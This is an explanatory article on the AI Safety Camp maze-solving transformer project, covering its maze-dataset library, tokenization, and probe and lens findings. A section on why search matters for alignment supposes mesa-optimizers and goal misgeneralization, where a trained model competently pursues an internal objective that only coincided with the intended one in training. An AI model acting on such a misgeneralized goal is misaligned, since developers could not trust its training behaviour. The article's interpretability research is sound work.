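# Understanding Search in Transformers: the AI Safety Camp project on maze-solving models

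## What the project wanted to find out, and why it chose mazes

Understanding Search in Transformers is a research project that started at AI Safety Camp in 2023. Its team trained small neural networks to find routes through mazes, then examined their internal workings to learn whether the networks evaluate possible future steps before selecting the next one. The team called this search. A network could instead use a heuristic, a learned shortcut that often gives the right step without looking ahead.

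AI Safety Camp is a non-profit initiative that runs programs for people who want to work together on reducing existential risk from AI, according to the page LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* (LessWrong is a web forum where many AI safety researchers post). The eighth camp ran online from 4 March to 18 June 2023, and fourteen teams formed, as Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu (2023), in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8*, recount. Michael Ivanitskiy, then a second-year PhD student in applied mathematics, led the maze team. The other members were Guillaume Corlouer, Chris Mathwin, Lucia Quirke, Can Rager, Tilman Räuker, Rusheb Shah, Alex Spies and Dan Valentine. Their work has outlasted the camp by some years:

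- 28 November 2022: NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, ask what it would take to find a search process inside a neural network.
- Before March 2023: Ivanitskiy writes the camp proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*.
- 7 May 2023: tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, publish the team's hypotheses on LessWrong.
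- September 2023: the team describes its maze-generating software in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023).
- December 2023: Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, report that they can read a maze's layout from a model's internal activity.
- 2024: a second camp proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, and a follow-up paper take up the question of whether the models use what they represent.
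- 21 October 2025: Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, describe the software again, in the *Journal of Open Source Software*.

### What a transformer does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a chatbot and mostly single cells of the grid in the maze models. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate a whole text or path, a program repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, using many example sequences, until the network predicts each next token well.

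Inside the model, every token has a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer, from first to last, adds its output to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives each earlier position a weight and copies information from the positions with the most weight. The other main component of a layer, the MLP, works on one position at a time.

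Information only flows upward through these layers, and their number is fixed, so a transformer can do only a limited number of operations one after another before it must produce a token. Much of the doubt about whether transformers search comes from this limit.

### Why search matters for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One worry is that training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself optimizes for an objective, possibly different from the one it was trained on. NicholasKees and janus took their definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which describes such a system as searching through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. If a capable model does this, its objective matters a great deal, and good behaviour in training does not establish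 what that objective is.

The team's first attempt to connect this worry to mazes was muddled. The May post described a system finding alternative objectives that were as "rewarding" for a "desired" outcome. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had studied a different type of maze-solving network, objected in the comments. He asked whether the system was the network or the training process, whether the network represented the objectives internally, and who desired the outcome. Rager conceded the point and gave an example. If the end of the maze were always in the top right corner during training, a model could learn to go to that corner, score perfectly, and fail as soon as the end moved. The team then rewrote the paragraph.

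The failure in Rager's example does not require search, since a model with a fixed habit of moving up and to the right would fail in the same way. But a model that searches can pursue the wrong goal competently, planning a route to the corner through mazes it has never seen. If its search process is a separate module that takes the target as an input, researchers might also be able to correct the model by finding the target and replacing it, which people in the field call retargeting the search.

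Search is hard to find in a model partly because nobody has a settled account of what it is. At Conjecture, an AI safety company, Ivanitskiy had worked with the people behind *Searching for Search* to look for search in a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. The work proved more ambitious than expected, and Ivanitskiy wrote afterwards that it was not really clear what "finding search" would mean. Textbook search algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and refine them. People often do something else, such as looking for a constraint that every good plan must meet. A chess player who spots a threat can rule out most moves without examining them, so a researcher who looked inside that player for a list of candidate moves would not find one.

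NicholasKees and janus also gave reasons to expect no search in transformers. Enumerating many states takes more computation than a single pass through the network allows. A layer also cannot pass information back to itself, so the model must learn a subroutine separately in several places if an algorithm calls it repeatedly. Transformers might instead rely on what they called a "giant bag of heuristics". *Searching for Searching for Search*, a reply written mostly in 2022 and posted in February 2024, calls the research direction "conceptually fraught to the point that it may not be worth pursuing".

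### The proposal and its first-step argument

The project used mazes to narrow the question. Their solutions are known, so a program can generate as many training examples as needed, and a researcher can draw a model's answer on a grid and see at once where it went wrong. In their poster on the project, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues add that small models are easier to analyse and that maze-solving is a good test of planning.

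Ivanitskiy's proposal had three aims. The project would try to understand mechanistically how transformers search on toy tasks, explore how to retarget that search, and look for scaling laws, or regular relations between a model's size and its skill at search. One planned experiment would test directly for mesa-optimization. Each cell of a maze would carry a random label, some labels would secretly count as targets, and the model would learn from examples of shortest paths to the nearest target. The researchers would then draw the labels from a different distribution and see whether the model still headed for the targets. If it didn't, the goal it had learned had only coincided with the intended one during training. The December 2023 paper reports no such experiment. Ivanitskiy did not think full success especially likely. He also wrote that if transformers turned out to be somehow incapable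 of search, this would be "really good news", because it would allow more time.

In the proposal's most interesting argument, Ivanitskiy wrote that if two openings from the start both look plausible and the model reliably takes the correct one, "it must be in some sense solving the entire maze by ...". The mazes the team began with have exactly one route between any two cells, so a wrong turn can never lead to the target without backtracking. The model also can't work out the route in writing first, because the tokens it writes are the path itself.

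The word "reliably" matters because a model can sometimes choose the right step without working out the whole route. In the May post's example, a maze of 36 cells with a route of 23 moves, the start at (0,0) connects to (0,1) and (1,0). The cell (1,0) appears only once in the list of connections, so it is a dead end. A model could reject it for that reason alone and take the right first step without working out the other 22. Over all pairs of start and target in the same maze, a random choice among the open neighbours is right 56% of the time. Stepping onto the target when it is next door, and otherwise never entering a dead end one cell long, raises that to 65%.

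Other shortcuts would help too, such as heading in the general direction of the target or recalling patterns that recur across mazes. But the example also has a fork where these shortcuts fail. Three moves in, at (2,1), one passage leads to (3,1), which is next to the target at (3,2) but separated from it by a wall. That passage ends two cells later. The correct move is away from the target to (2,0), and from there the path takes another 19 moves around the edge of the grid. Success at forks like this one, in unfamiliar mazes, would be far better evidence that a model can solve mazes than a high average over first steps.

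The averages that Ivanitskiy and colleagues later measured fall in between. On mazes of this type and size, their stronger model chose the first step correctly 86.7% of the time. Their other model, which they had trained only on mazes without forks, was correct 67.2% of the time, about the same as the two simple rules in the example. A score of two thirds is therefore easy to reach. The stronger model's score is harder to explain by shortcuts, but it still got about one first step in eight wrong, and an average cannot show whether the errors are concentrated at the forks where shortcuts fail.

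### The hypotheses of May 2023

By May the team had turned "find search" into guesses about particular mechanisms. The simplest guesses were about how a model reads the maze. A lattice-adjacency head would be an attention head that, for a given cell, attends to the neighboring cells on the grid, whether or not a wall separates them. An adjacency circuit would also account for walls. Given a cell, it would find where that cell appears in the list of connections and then pick out the cell on the other side of each connection. The team expected this to take at least two attention layers. Even a model that merely follows corridors would need this much, so finding either mechanism would be little evidence that the model searches.

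Two further hypotheses describe ways the model might make the maze smaller. It might give extra weight to bottlenecks, an idea the team took from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, or it might discard dead ends. A recurrent network trained on pictures of mazes appears to discard dead ends by removing, at each step, every cell with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal, until only the route is left. This method solves the entire maze without comparing routes, which exposes a gap in the first-step argument. Whether it counts as search depends on the definition, and the team placed some of its hypotheses on a continuum between search and heuristics.

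The remaining hypotheses come closest to planning. The model might represent its target explicitly in some layer, which would make retargeting possible. It might build several paths in parallel and keep the shortest. At a fork, it should also represent the steps still to come, since the right choice depends on them. The team proposed testing this last idea with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's activations, in this case whether a given cell lies on the future path. *Searching for Search* had already warned about the limits of such probes. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may actually be detecting how many pieces are left on the board, and even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information.

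The limit on layers shapes all of these guesses. A model with fewer layers than the path has steps must deal with several steps at once, and tilmanr and colleagues suggested that it might treat a whole corridor between two forks as a single step.

They also planned to test behaviour on unfamiliar mazes, including larger ones, ones with loops, and open fields with no walls. A model that searches should cope better with these than one that has memorized patterns. For comparison, they proposed a baseline solver that obeys the walls, never backtracks and picks at random at forks. A later commenter, megasilverfist, pointed out a problem with testing on mazes that contain loops. In the training mazes the only route is also the shortest, so the model can't tell from the data whether the task is to find the shortest path or just any path. It could learn a real search procedure and still return long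 routes in mazes with more than one. That would be a small, harmless example of what the project was looking for, a learned objective that matched the intended one only in training.

The team foresaw three outcomes. The model might memorize every maze, which they considered uninteresting and thought they could avoid by adjusting the training. It might learn heuristics without search, perhaps along with an internal model of the maze. Or it might learn to search, and they expected that search to run over heuristics rather than cell by cell. They thought it "fairly plausible" that no systematic search would appear, and warned that a sophisticated search can be hard to distinguish from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a 2025 paper on finding connections in graphs, reports that small transformers can learn to search when given the right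 training distribution.

### What the team promised to publish

In the proposal, Ivanitskiy promised that if the team found no proper model of the search process, it would at least write a blog post on what it had done and why it had failed. In its May post, the team promised experimental results in its next post and invited readers to predict them.

That next post does not seem to exist. The LessWrong page of Räuker, the first-listed author, shows only *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, and the GitHub page of Understanding Search, the project's open-source organization, links to one post on "research intuitions" and two papers. Megasilverfist, a reader who came to the May post about two years late and hoped to predict the findings before reading them, could not find a follow-up and got an error from the project's old GitHub address. Megasilverfist then worked out that the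 December 2023 paper was probably the sequel, and it does contain the promised results. The post on why the work failed seems never to have appeared either, although the paper left the circuits responsible for solving mazes to future work, which is close to the situation in which Ivanitskiy had promised to publish that post.

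## How a maze becomes text for a transformer

To test its hypotheses, the team needed many mazes in a form that a transformer can read. Existing maze software mostly produced pictures and gave users little control over the kind of maze, so the team wrote its own Python package, maze-dataset. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, the 2023 paper that introduced the package, presents it mainly as a tool for studying how models respond to data unlike their training data.

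### From a few settings to a solved maze

A user chooses the size of the grid, the number of mazes, a random seed and a generator, which is the algorithm that decides where the passages go. The library makes each maze, picks two cells at random from the connected part of it, and finds the shortest path between them with A*, a standard search algorithm that prioritizes cells where the distance covered plus the estimated distance remaining is low. Filters can discard mazes, such as duplicates or those whose route is too short. Finally, the library converts the remaining mazes into tokens, or into images for image-processing networks.

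The training data includes the route that the A* search algorithm finds through each maze, but not the cells it examined and abandoned. If the model searches, it has to develop its own method.

Most of the mazes in the project come from randomized depth-first search (RDFS), which starts with every wall in place. The algorithm moves from a random cell to a random unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between them, and repeats this until it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours. Then it backs up to the last cell that still has one and continues from there, until it has visited every cell. The maze has no loops because the algorithm only opens passages into unvisited cells. The forkless version stops at the first dead end instead of backing up, which produces a single winding corridor and usually leaves some cells unconnected.

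Wilson's algorithm also makes mazes without loops, but every possible loop-free maze is equally likely. On a 3×3 grid, each has a one in 192 chance. The algorithm takes a random walk from a cell outside the maze until it reaches the maze, erasing any loops it makes along the way, and then adds the remaining path. RDFS favours mazes with long corridors and few branches, as *Performative Thinking?* (2025) points out. For that study, researchers trained models on Wilson mazes and tested them on mazes from other generators.

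Percolation opens each possible connection with probability p, independently of the others, so the result can have loops, cut-off regions or both. RDFS with percolation starts from an RDFS maze and opens each remaining wall with probability p. Since the RDFS maze connects all the cells, every extra opening creates a loop. On a 6×6 grid, RDFS leaves 25 walls between neighbouring cells. The team's 2023 experiments used a p of 0.1, which adds 2.5 openings on average to a maze of that size.

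The 2025 version of the library has two more loop-free generators. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the possible connections in random order and opens each one that joins two regions not yet connected. Recursive division starts from an open grid and repeatedly divides it with walls that have one gap each. The times below are averages over all the grid sizes Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested for their 2025 paper.

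| Generator | Can it create loops? | Does it connect every cell? | Time per maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDFS | No | Yes | 28.0 ms |
| Forkless RDFS | No | Usually not | 2.7 ms |
| Wilson's algorithm | No | Yes | 676.5 ms |
| Percolation | Yes | Not always | 50.2 ms (p = 1) |
| RDFS with percolation | Yes | Yes | 43.9 ms (p = 0.1) |
| Kruskal's algorithm | No | Yes | 12.8 ms |
| Recursive division | No | Yes | 10.2 ms |

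### A 3×3 maze, stored and written out

The 2025 paper illustrates the storage format with a small maze. The library names each cell by its row and column, counting from (0,0) at the top left:

```
(0,0)--(0,1)  (0,2)
  |      |      |
(1,0)  (1,1)--(1,2)
                |
(2,0)--(2,1)--(2,2)
```

It stores the maze as an array A of zeros and ones, of size 2 × rows × columns. A[0,i,j] is 1 if a passage leads down from cell (i,j) to (i+1,j), and A[1,i,j] is 1 if a passage leads right to (i,j+1):

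```
A[0], down    A[1], right
1 1 1         1 0 0
0 0 1         0 1 0
0 0 0         1 1 0
```

The bottom row of A[0] and the right-hand column of A[1] are always 0, because those passages would leave the grid. The other 12 entries cover each pair of neighbouring cells once, so a program checking whether (2,0) has a passage upwards has to look at the entry for the cell above it, A[0,1,0], which is 0. A full adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for every cell, would take 81 entries instead of 18.

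Eight of the entries are 1, and eight connections are just enough to join nine cells, so the maze has no loops. Cells (1,0) and (2,0) touch, but the route between them takes seven steps. With these two as start and target, the library would produce a text like this, where ↔ stands for a connector token:

- **Connections:** (2,1) ↔ (2,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ; (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ; (1,0) ↔ (0,0) ; (1,1) ↔ (1,2) ; (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ; (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ; (0,1) ↔ (1,1) ;
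- **Start:** (1,0)
- **Target:** (2,0)
- **Path:** (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)

In the real text, special marker tokens open and close each of the four parts. Each connection takes four tokens: two cells, the connector and a semicolon. The eight connections take 32 tokens, and the whole prompt, which ends with the marker that opens the path, takes 41. The model must then write the eight cells of the path and the closing marker. It has only one real choice, at (1,2), where it must go down to (2,2) rather than up into the dead end at (0,2). For a 6×6 RDFS maze, the connections alone take 140 tokens.

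### What the text hides and what it reveals

A person can tell that (1,0) and (2,0) are neighbours because their row numbers differ by one, but the model receives each cell as a single arbitrary token, without its row and column numbers. Before training, the token for (1,0) is no more related to the token for (2,0) than to the token for any other cell. The model has to learn the geometry from many mazes, in which only neighbouring cells appear on either side of a connector. The order of the list doesn't help, because the library shuffles it.

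The list does not include walls. A model can infer the wall between (1,0) and (2,0) only if it can tell that the cells are neighbours and that none of the eight connections joins them. Following a route requires only the connections. Counting how often each cell appears in them is enough to identify (0,2), which appears once, as a dead end and (1,2), which appears three times, as a fork.

The model can output an invalid path, because at each step it can write any token in its vocabulary, including a marker or a cell on the far side of the grid. A model that had learned the geometry but ignored the walls might answer the example with (1,0) (2,0), taking one step instead of seven. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not prevent this in their 2023 experiments, so they had to measure separately whether a path was valid and whether it reached the target.

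The library numbers the cell tokens so that a small maze uses the same ones as the top-left corner of a large maze. A model trained on large mazes can therefore also run on smaller ones. The follow-up paper, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), used the same scheme, mainly because a unique token for every cell makes a model easier to analyse with standard tools.

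By 2025 the library had replaced its few fixed schemes with a tokenizer that has 19 settings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues put the number of possible tokenizers at over 5.8 million, though many differ only in where they place optional delimiters. Other settings would change the problem that the model faces. According to understanding-search's documentation page *maze_dataset.tokenization*, a user can split each cell into separate row and column tokens, which reveals part of the geometry. The list can include the walls, or include each connection in both directions. The path can consist of compass directions or of the forks alone, and listing only the forks might lead a model to treat them differently from cells where the next step is obvious.

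The library mainly supports mazes on flat rectangular grids. Its storage format could also represent grids that wrap around at the edges, but the solver and plotting tools can't handle them. A maze with loops may have several shortest routes, and the stored solution is whichever one A* finds, so a test that requires an exact match will mark some correct answers wrong. If a user asks for loops and also requires the start and target to be dead ends, a maze may contain no suitable cells. The 2025 version can estimate how often a given combination of settings will succeed. The 2023 paper mentions plans to add Prim's algorithm, but the source code in understanding-search's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* labels that generator "broken" and runs a variant of RDFS instead.

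### Testing models on unfamiliar mazes

The team plans to test models on unfamiliar mazes, which requires control over the generator. A model that can follow corridors already gets most steps right on RDFS mazes, because the corridors are long, but it would do worse on mazes with more frequent forks. A test on other mazes is informative only if the researcher knows exactly how they differ from the training mazes, so the library saves the generator and its settings in the same file as the mazes.

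Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, including Ivanitskiy, found in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) that small differences can matter a great deal. They tested two networks that other researchers had trained to take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the route. DT-Net is a recurrent network, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run more iterations on a harder maze. PI-Net is an implicit network, which solves for an internal state that its block leaves unchanged and computes the answer from that state. Both were trained on 50,000 RDFS mazes of 9×9 pixels, which is only 5×5 cells because walls take up pixels too. None of the mazes had loops, and every start was a dead end.

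With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze, 100 at each size up to 99×99 pixels. Its internal state usually kept alternating between two points, but this did not affect its accuracy. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse above 59×59. Just allowing the start to have more than one open neighbour reduced accuracy on mazes of the training size from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. Loops also made both networks less accurate, and extra iterations did not help.

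The errors on mazes with loops are further evidence that DT-Net works by discarding dead ends, a method called dead-end filling. This method leaves any loop in its answer because a loop has no dead end to start from, and DT-Net left the loops in too. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when the answer was wrong. The match holds only when the start is at a dead end. DT-Net often fails when the start has several open neighbours, which dead-end filling handles without difficulty.

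Megasilverfist's point about the team's own training mazes also applies here, because filling in the dead ends of a maze without loops leaves exactly the shortest route. Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a different goal from the intended one. That description may be too strong for DT-Net, which could be applying the wrong rule without representing any goal.

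More varied training data solved only part of the problem. The researchers trained new copies of DT-Net, along with a simpler implicit network, on mazes with some loops. Raising the percolation value from 0 to just 0.01, which puts a loop in about 15% of mazes of this size, greatly increased overall accuracy. But as they raised it further, the networks became worse at solving mazes larger than those they had trained on, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' output to any algorithm. Neither type of network is a transformer, so these numbers do not apply to the team's own models. The results still make it risky to infer that a network has learned a general method only because it solves larger mazes.

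### Other users, and the state of the code

In the 2025 paper, Ivanitskiy and colleagues list eight works by other groups that use the library. These works include research on diffusion models, a benchmark of questions about videos, and Nolte and colleagues' comparison of next-token training with training to predict several steps ahead.

Dao and Vu (2025), in *AlphaMaze*, generated 530,000 5×5 RDFS mazes to train and test a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote their own text format, which lists the walls around every cell. Training on example solutions brought the model to 86% on a benchmark of 100 mazes, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 93%. Half of the benchmark mazes need four steps or fewer and only ten need more than eight, so the score is weak evidence about long routes.

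In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead tested general-purpose language models, without special training, on RDFS mazes with a percolation value of 0.2. They gave the models each maze as either a list of connections or a grid of characters. When told to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 model, solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes from the list but only 34% from the grid. The researchers concluded that such models lack a robust spatial world model. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the stored solution, which probably understates accuracy in mazes with loops. But this can't easily explain the gap, because the mazes were the same in both formats.

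The team kept the code for training and analysing its own transformers in a separate package, which is in worse condition. The front page of understanding-search's *Maze Transformer* has a warning that maze-dataset and TransformerLens, a library for examining the inside of transformers, have both changed significantly since anyone last maintained the package, and that it may not work with their latest versions. Rerunning the 2023 experiments will probably require older versions of both.

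## What the 2023 paper found inside the models

The team trained many transformers on these maze texts and picked two for close study in its December 2023 paper. The smaller one, nicknamed hallway, learned from 3 million mazes without forks, so it only had to follow corridors. The larger one, jirpy, learned from 5 million mazes of several kinds, including some with forks. On their poster, Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that hallway has 1.2 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 6 layers with 4 attention heads each. Jirpy has 9.6 million parameters and 12 layers with 16 heads each.

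A table in the paper's appendix swaps the parameter counts of hallway and jirpy. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × width² parameters per layer, where the width is the length of its vectors. Across all layers, this gives about 1.2 million parameters for hallway, whose width is 128, and about 9.4 million for jirpy, whose width is 256. The table also lists six passes through jirpy's training data, but its caption mentions only one.

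### How well the models solve mazes

The team tested each model on 256 mazes of each kind, so every percentage below has a margin of error of several points. A rollout is the whole path a model writes. It is exactly correct if it matches the stored solution, and valid if every step follows a connection, even if it doesn't reach the target. The last two rows show results for tests of a single step.

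| RDFS mazes | hallway, 6×6 | jirpy, 6×6 | hallway, 7×7 | jirpy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 24.2% | 82.4% | 36.7% | 29.3% |
| Valid | 37.5% | 84.0% | 41.4% | 29.7% |
| Reaches the target | 94.5% | 99.2% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Correct first step | 67.2% | 86.7% | 65.6% | 60.2% |
| Correct step at a random point | 90.2% | 98.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Hallway reached the target in 94.5% of the 6×6 mazes, but only 37.5% of its paths were valid. So in at least 57% of the mazes, it reached the target by going through a wall or jumping to a distant cell. The target is in the prompt and every training path ends with it, so a model can easily learn to write it last. Getting the cells in between right is much harder. Even on 6×6 forkless mazes, the kind Hallway had trained on, only 54.3% of its paths were valid and 38.3% were exactly correct.

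Jirpy reached the target illegally less often, but most of its failures were still of this kind. On 6×6 mazes, 17.6% of its paths were not exactly correct, and at least 15% of all its paths reached the target illegally. After a wrong turn in a maze without loops, a model can only stop, turn back or break through a wall, and the training data contains no examples of any of these.

The first step is harder than most later ones because there is no previous cell to rule out. In the middle of a corridor, one of the two open neighbours is the cell the model just left, so a model that never turns back has only one way to go. At the start, both directions are open and the right one depends on where the target is. This is true even in a forkless maze, where hallway got 71.5% of first steps right.

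Jirpy took the wrong first step in 13.3% of the 6×6 mazes and failed to solve 17.6%. If the two samples are comparable, about three quarters of its failures began with the first step, where looking ahead would help most. That fits the team's finding that jirpy's accuracy was roughly the same for short and long paths. A baseline solver that follows corridors and guesses at forks showed the same pattern, so this pattern alone is not a sign of planning.

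On 6×6 mazes with some loops, jirpy reached the target every time. Its paths were valid in 87.1% of cases but matched the stored solution in only 70.7%, so in about one maze in six it found a valid route other than the stored one. Some of these routes may be just as short. Others may be longer, as megasilverfist predicted for a model that had learned to find any path rather than the shortest. The published numbers don't separate the two.

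Jirpy's performance probably collapsed on 7×7 mazes more because of the length of the prompt than the size of the grid. The connections of a 7×7 RDFS maze take 192 tokens, compared with 140 for 6×6, and jirpy had only trained on mazes that were dense within a 6×6 area. On 7×7 forkless mazes, which have far fewer connections, it solved 52.7%, up from 38.7% on 6×6. The team later trained models with relative position encodings, which represent how far apart two tokens are rather than where each one is in the text. According to the poster, these models perform much better on mazes of unfamiliar sizes.

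### Distances between cells

A transformer first looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. The team measured the distance from each cell's embedding to every other cell's, plotted these distances on the grid, and found a spatial pattern in both models. The models had learned some of the grid's geometry from training on lists of connections.

tilmanr and colleagues had expected something like this, because they had seen models jump over walls into adjacent cells, a mistake that requires some idea of which cells are adjacent. But a cell has the same embedding in every maze, so embeddings can only represent the grid. A model has to work out where the walls are in a particular maze in its later layers.

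### A head that respects walls

To find out which parts of hallway keep it on legal paths, the team used direct logit attribution. The method relies on the fact that the final residual stream is a sum of the outputs of all the model's components. The model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, by taking the dot product of this final vector with a vector that belongs to the token. A dot product with a sum can be split into parts:

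```
logit(t) = x · u(t)
         = e · u(t)  +  Σ a(l,h) · u(t)  +  Σ m(l) · u(t)
```

Here x is the final residual stream and u(t) is the output vector of token t. The other terms are the initial embedding e, the output a(l,h) of head h in layer l, and the output m(l) of the MLP in layer l. The product a(l,h) · u(t) is how much that head directly raises or lowers the score of token t. (Transformers usually rescale x before this step, so researchers apply the same rescaling to every part.)

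The team plotted these contributions on the maze for individual heads. In hallway, head 3 of layer 5 favoured cells with an open passage from the current cell, and the team called such heads adjacency heads. The software the team used numbers layers from zero, so layer 5 is hallway's last layer, where a head can act directly on the choice of the next cell.

In the 3×3 maze of the previous section, an ideal adjacency head at (1,0) would raise the score of (0,0) but not those of (1,1) and (2,0), which are behind walls. At the fork (1,2), it would raise the dead end (0,2) as much as the correct cell (2,2). Hallway only had to learn to follow corridors, and a model could do that with such a head and a rule against turning back. The head is therefore evidence for the adjacency circuit the team had predicted in May, but it provides little evidence about search. It also can't be very reliable, because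 so many of hallway's paths go through walls.

Direct logit attribution also leaves out most of the mechanism. A head in an early layer might find the relevant connections and pass them to head 3 while contributing almost nothing directly. The team also didn't switch off head 3 to see whether hallway would then break more walls. The published workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), is more careful about adjacency heads. Its abstract calls the evidence for them "preliminary" and says they "may play a role" in computing valid paths, whereas the 2023 abstract called them "implicated in finding valid subsequent tokens".

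### Reading the maze from a single token

The paper's best-known result concerns jirpy. The team took the residual stream at PATH_START, the marker that ends the prompt, and tried to read the entire maze from that one vector of 256 numbers. For each cell and each of the four directions, they trained a linear probe to predict whether there is a wall:

```
p(wall) = σ(w · x + b)
```

The vector x is the residual stream after a given layer, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe predicts a wall if that value is above a threshold. A probe this simple can do little computation, so if it succeeds, the model must already have put the information into an accessible form.

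The probes worked best at layer 2 of jirpy and got worse in later layers. Five of the team's models had both high maze-solving accuracy and probe accuracy above 90%. Layer 2 was also the best layer in four of them, and layer 3 was best in the fifth. The poster shows mazes reconstructed from jirpy's activations. The team says it did not cherry-pick these examples, which look much like the originals, with some walls missing and some extra.

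It is odd that jirpy represents the maze at PATH_START, because predicting the next token doesn't require knowing where the walls are. That token is always the start cell, which jirpy can copy from the prompt. It did so correctly in every test on RDFS mazes, but only 86.7% of the time on forkless 6×6 mazes. Jirpy may assemble the maze at PATH_START so that it can retrieve it at later tokens while writing the path, or the information may be a by-product that no later layer reads.

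The team did not publish a baseline for the probes, but a rough one can be calculated for 6×6 RDFS mazes. With 36 cells and four directions, there are 144 probes. Of these, 24 concern the outer wall, which is always there. The other 120 cover the 60 possible passages, once from each side, and 35 of those passages are open. Someone who always guesses "wall" at the edge and "open" everywhere else is right 24 + 70 = 94 times out of 144, or 65%, without looking at the model.

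An accuracy above 90% is far better than that, though the automatic correct answers at the edge inflate it slightly. If the probes are 90% accurate overall, they are 88% accurate on the inner passages, which means they get about seven of the 60 wrong. In a maze without loops, one wrong passage can change or block the route. Since jirpy solves 82.4% of these mazes, either its probes are well above 90% accurate or it contains information that the probes don't detect.

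A trained probe could also beat 65% without the model having assembled a maze. Even an untrained transformer mixes earlier tokens together, so a probe might pick up how often each cell appears in the list, and a cell with three connections is more likely to be open on any given side. The standard control in research on the board game Othello is to test probes on an untrained copy of the network as well. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves and used probes to read the board position from its activations. Always guessing that a square is empty is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong 27–29% of the time on the untrained network and 20–23% on the trained one, so most of their improvement over guessing did not come from training the network. Nonlinear probes got the error below 2% on the trained network,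 but only to about 25% on the untrained one.

The maze team reported no untrained control, although its probes on early versions of jirpy, described below, partly make up for that.

Work on Othello also shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers define what it should predict. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reanalysed the same network. The best accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6% when they predicted whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) concluded that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, also learn the layout of the board.

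A maze model might organize its information in a way that probes for single walls capture badly. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents the board by row, column and box rather than cell by cell. The equivalent in a maze might be corridors or regions, which the maze team did not test for.

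The team also found that the very best of the models it trained had a maze representation that the probes could read, but the probes found none in some others that also solved mazes well. Either those models do well without representing the whole maze, or they store it in another form or at another token.

Nanda and colleagues point out that probing is correlational, so they tested whether the Othello network uses the board information they had found with probes. They shifted its activations in the probe's direction for a different board, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. The 2023 maze paper contains no such intervention, and Spies and colleagues later wrote that intervening on features found with linear probes had been difficult in the earlier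 work.

### How the prediction changes from layer to layer

The team's second way of looking inside jirpy was the Tuned Lens, a method that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It estimates what a transformer would predict if it had to stop after a given layer. An older method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at that layer and converts it directly into scores for the next token, skipping all the remaining layers. The results are often nonsense, because layers can represent the same thing in different ways. The Tuned Lens first translates the vector into the form that the last layer uses:

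```
TunedLens(x) = LogitLens(A · x + b)
```

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. This is an advantage over ordinary probes, which are trained on the correct answers and can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's output.

The team applied the lens to the cells in 50 rollouts. At each layer, it compared the probability of cells connected to the current one with the probability of cells that are adjacent but not connected. A model that used only the grid's geometry would treat both kinds alike. After the first layer, the lens already gave a good deal of information about whether the next token would be a cell. After layer 2, connected cells became more probable relative to the others, and the difference grew in later layers.

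The linear probes are also most accurate at layer 2, which fits a model that first assembles the maze and then uses it to rule out illegal steps. But two separate processes that happen to run at the same depth could produce the same timing. A model that follows corridors would also need to rule out illegal steps, and the team's measurement does not distinguish connected cells on the route from those in a dead end.

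### When the representation forms

Some networks do well only on their training examples for a long time, then suddenly become good at new ones as well. Researchers call this grokking, and earlier work had linked it to the formation of structured representations. The team looked for a similar link by training probes on copies of both models saved at different points in training.

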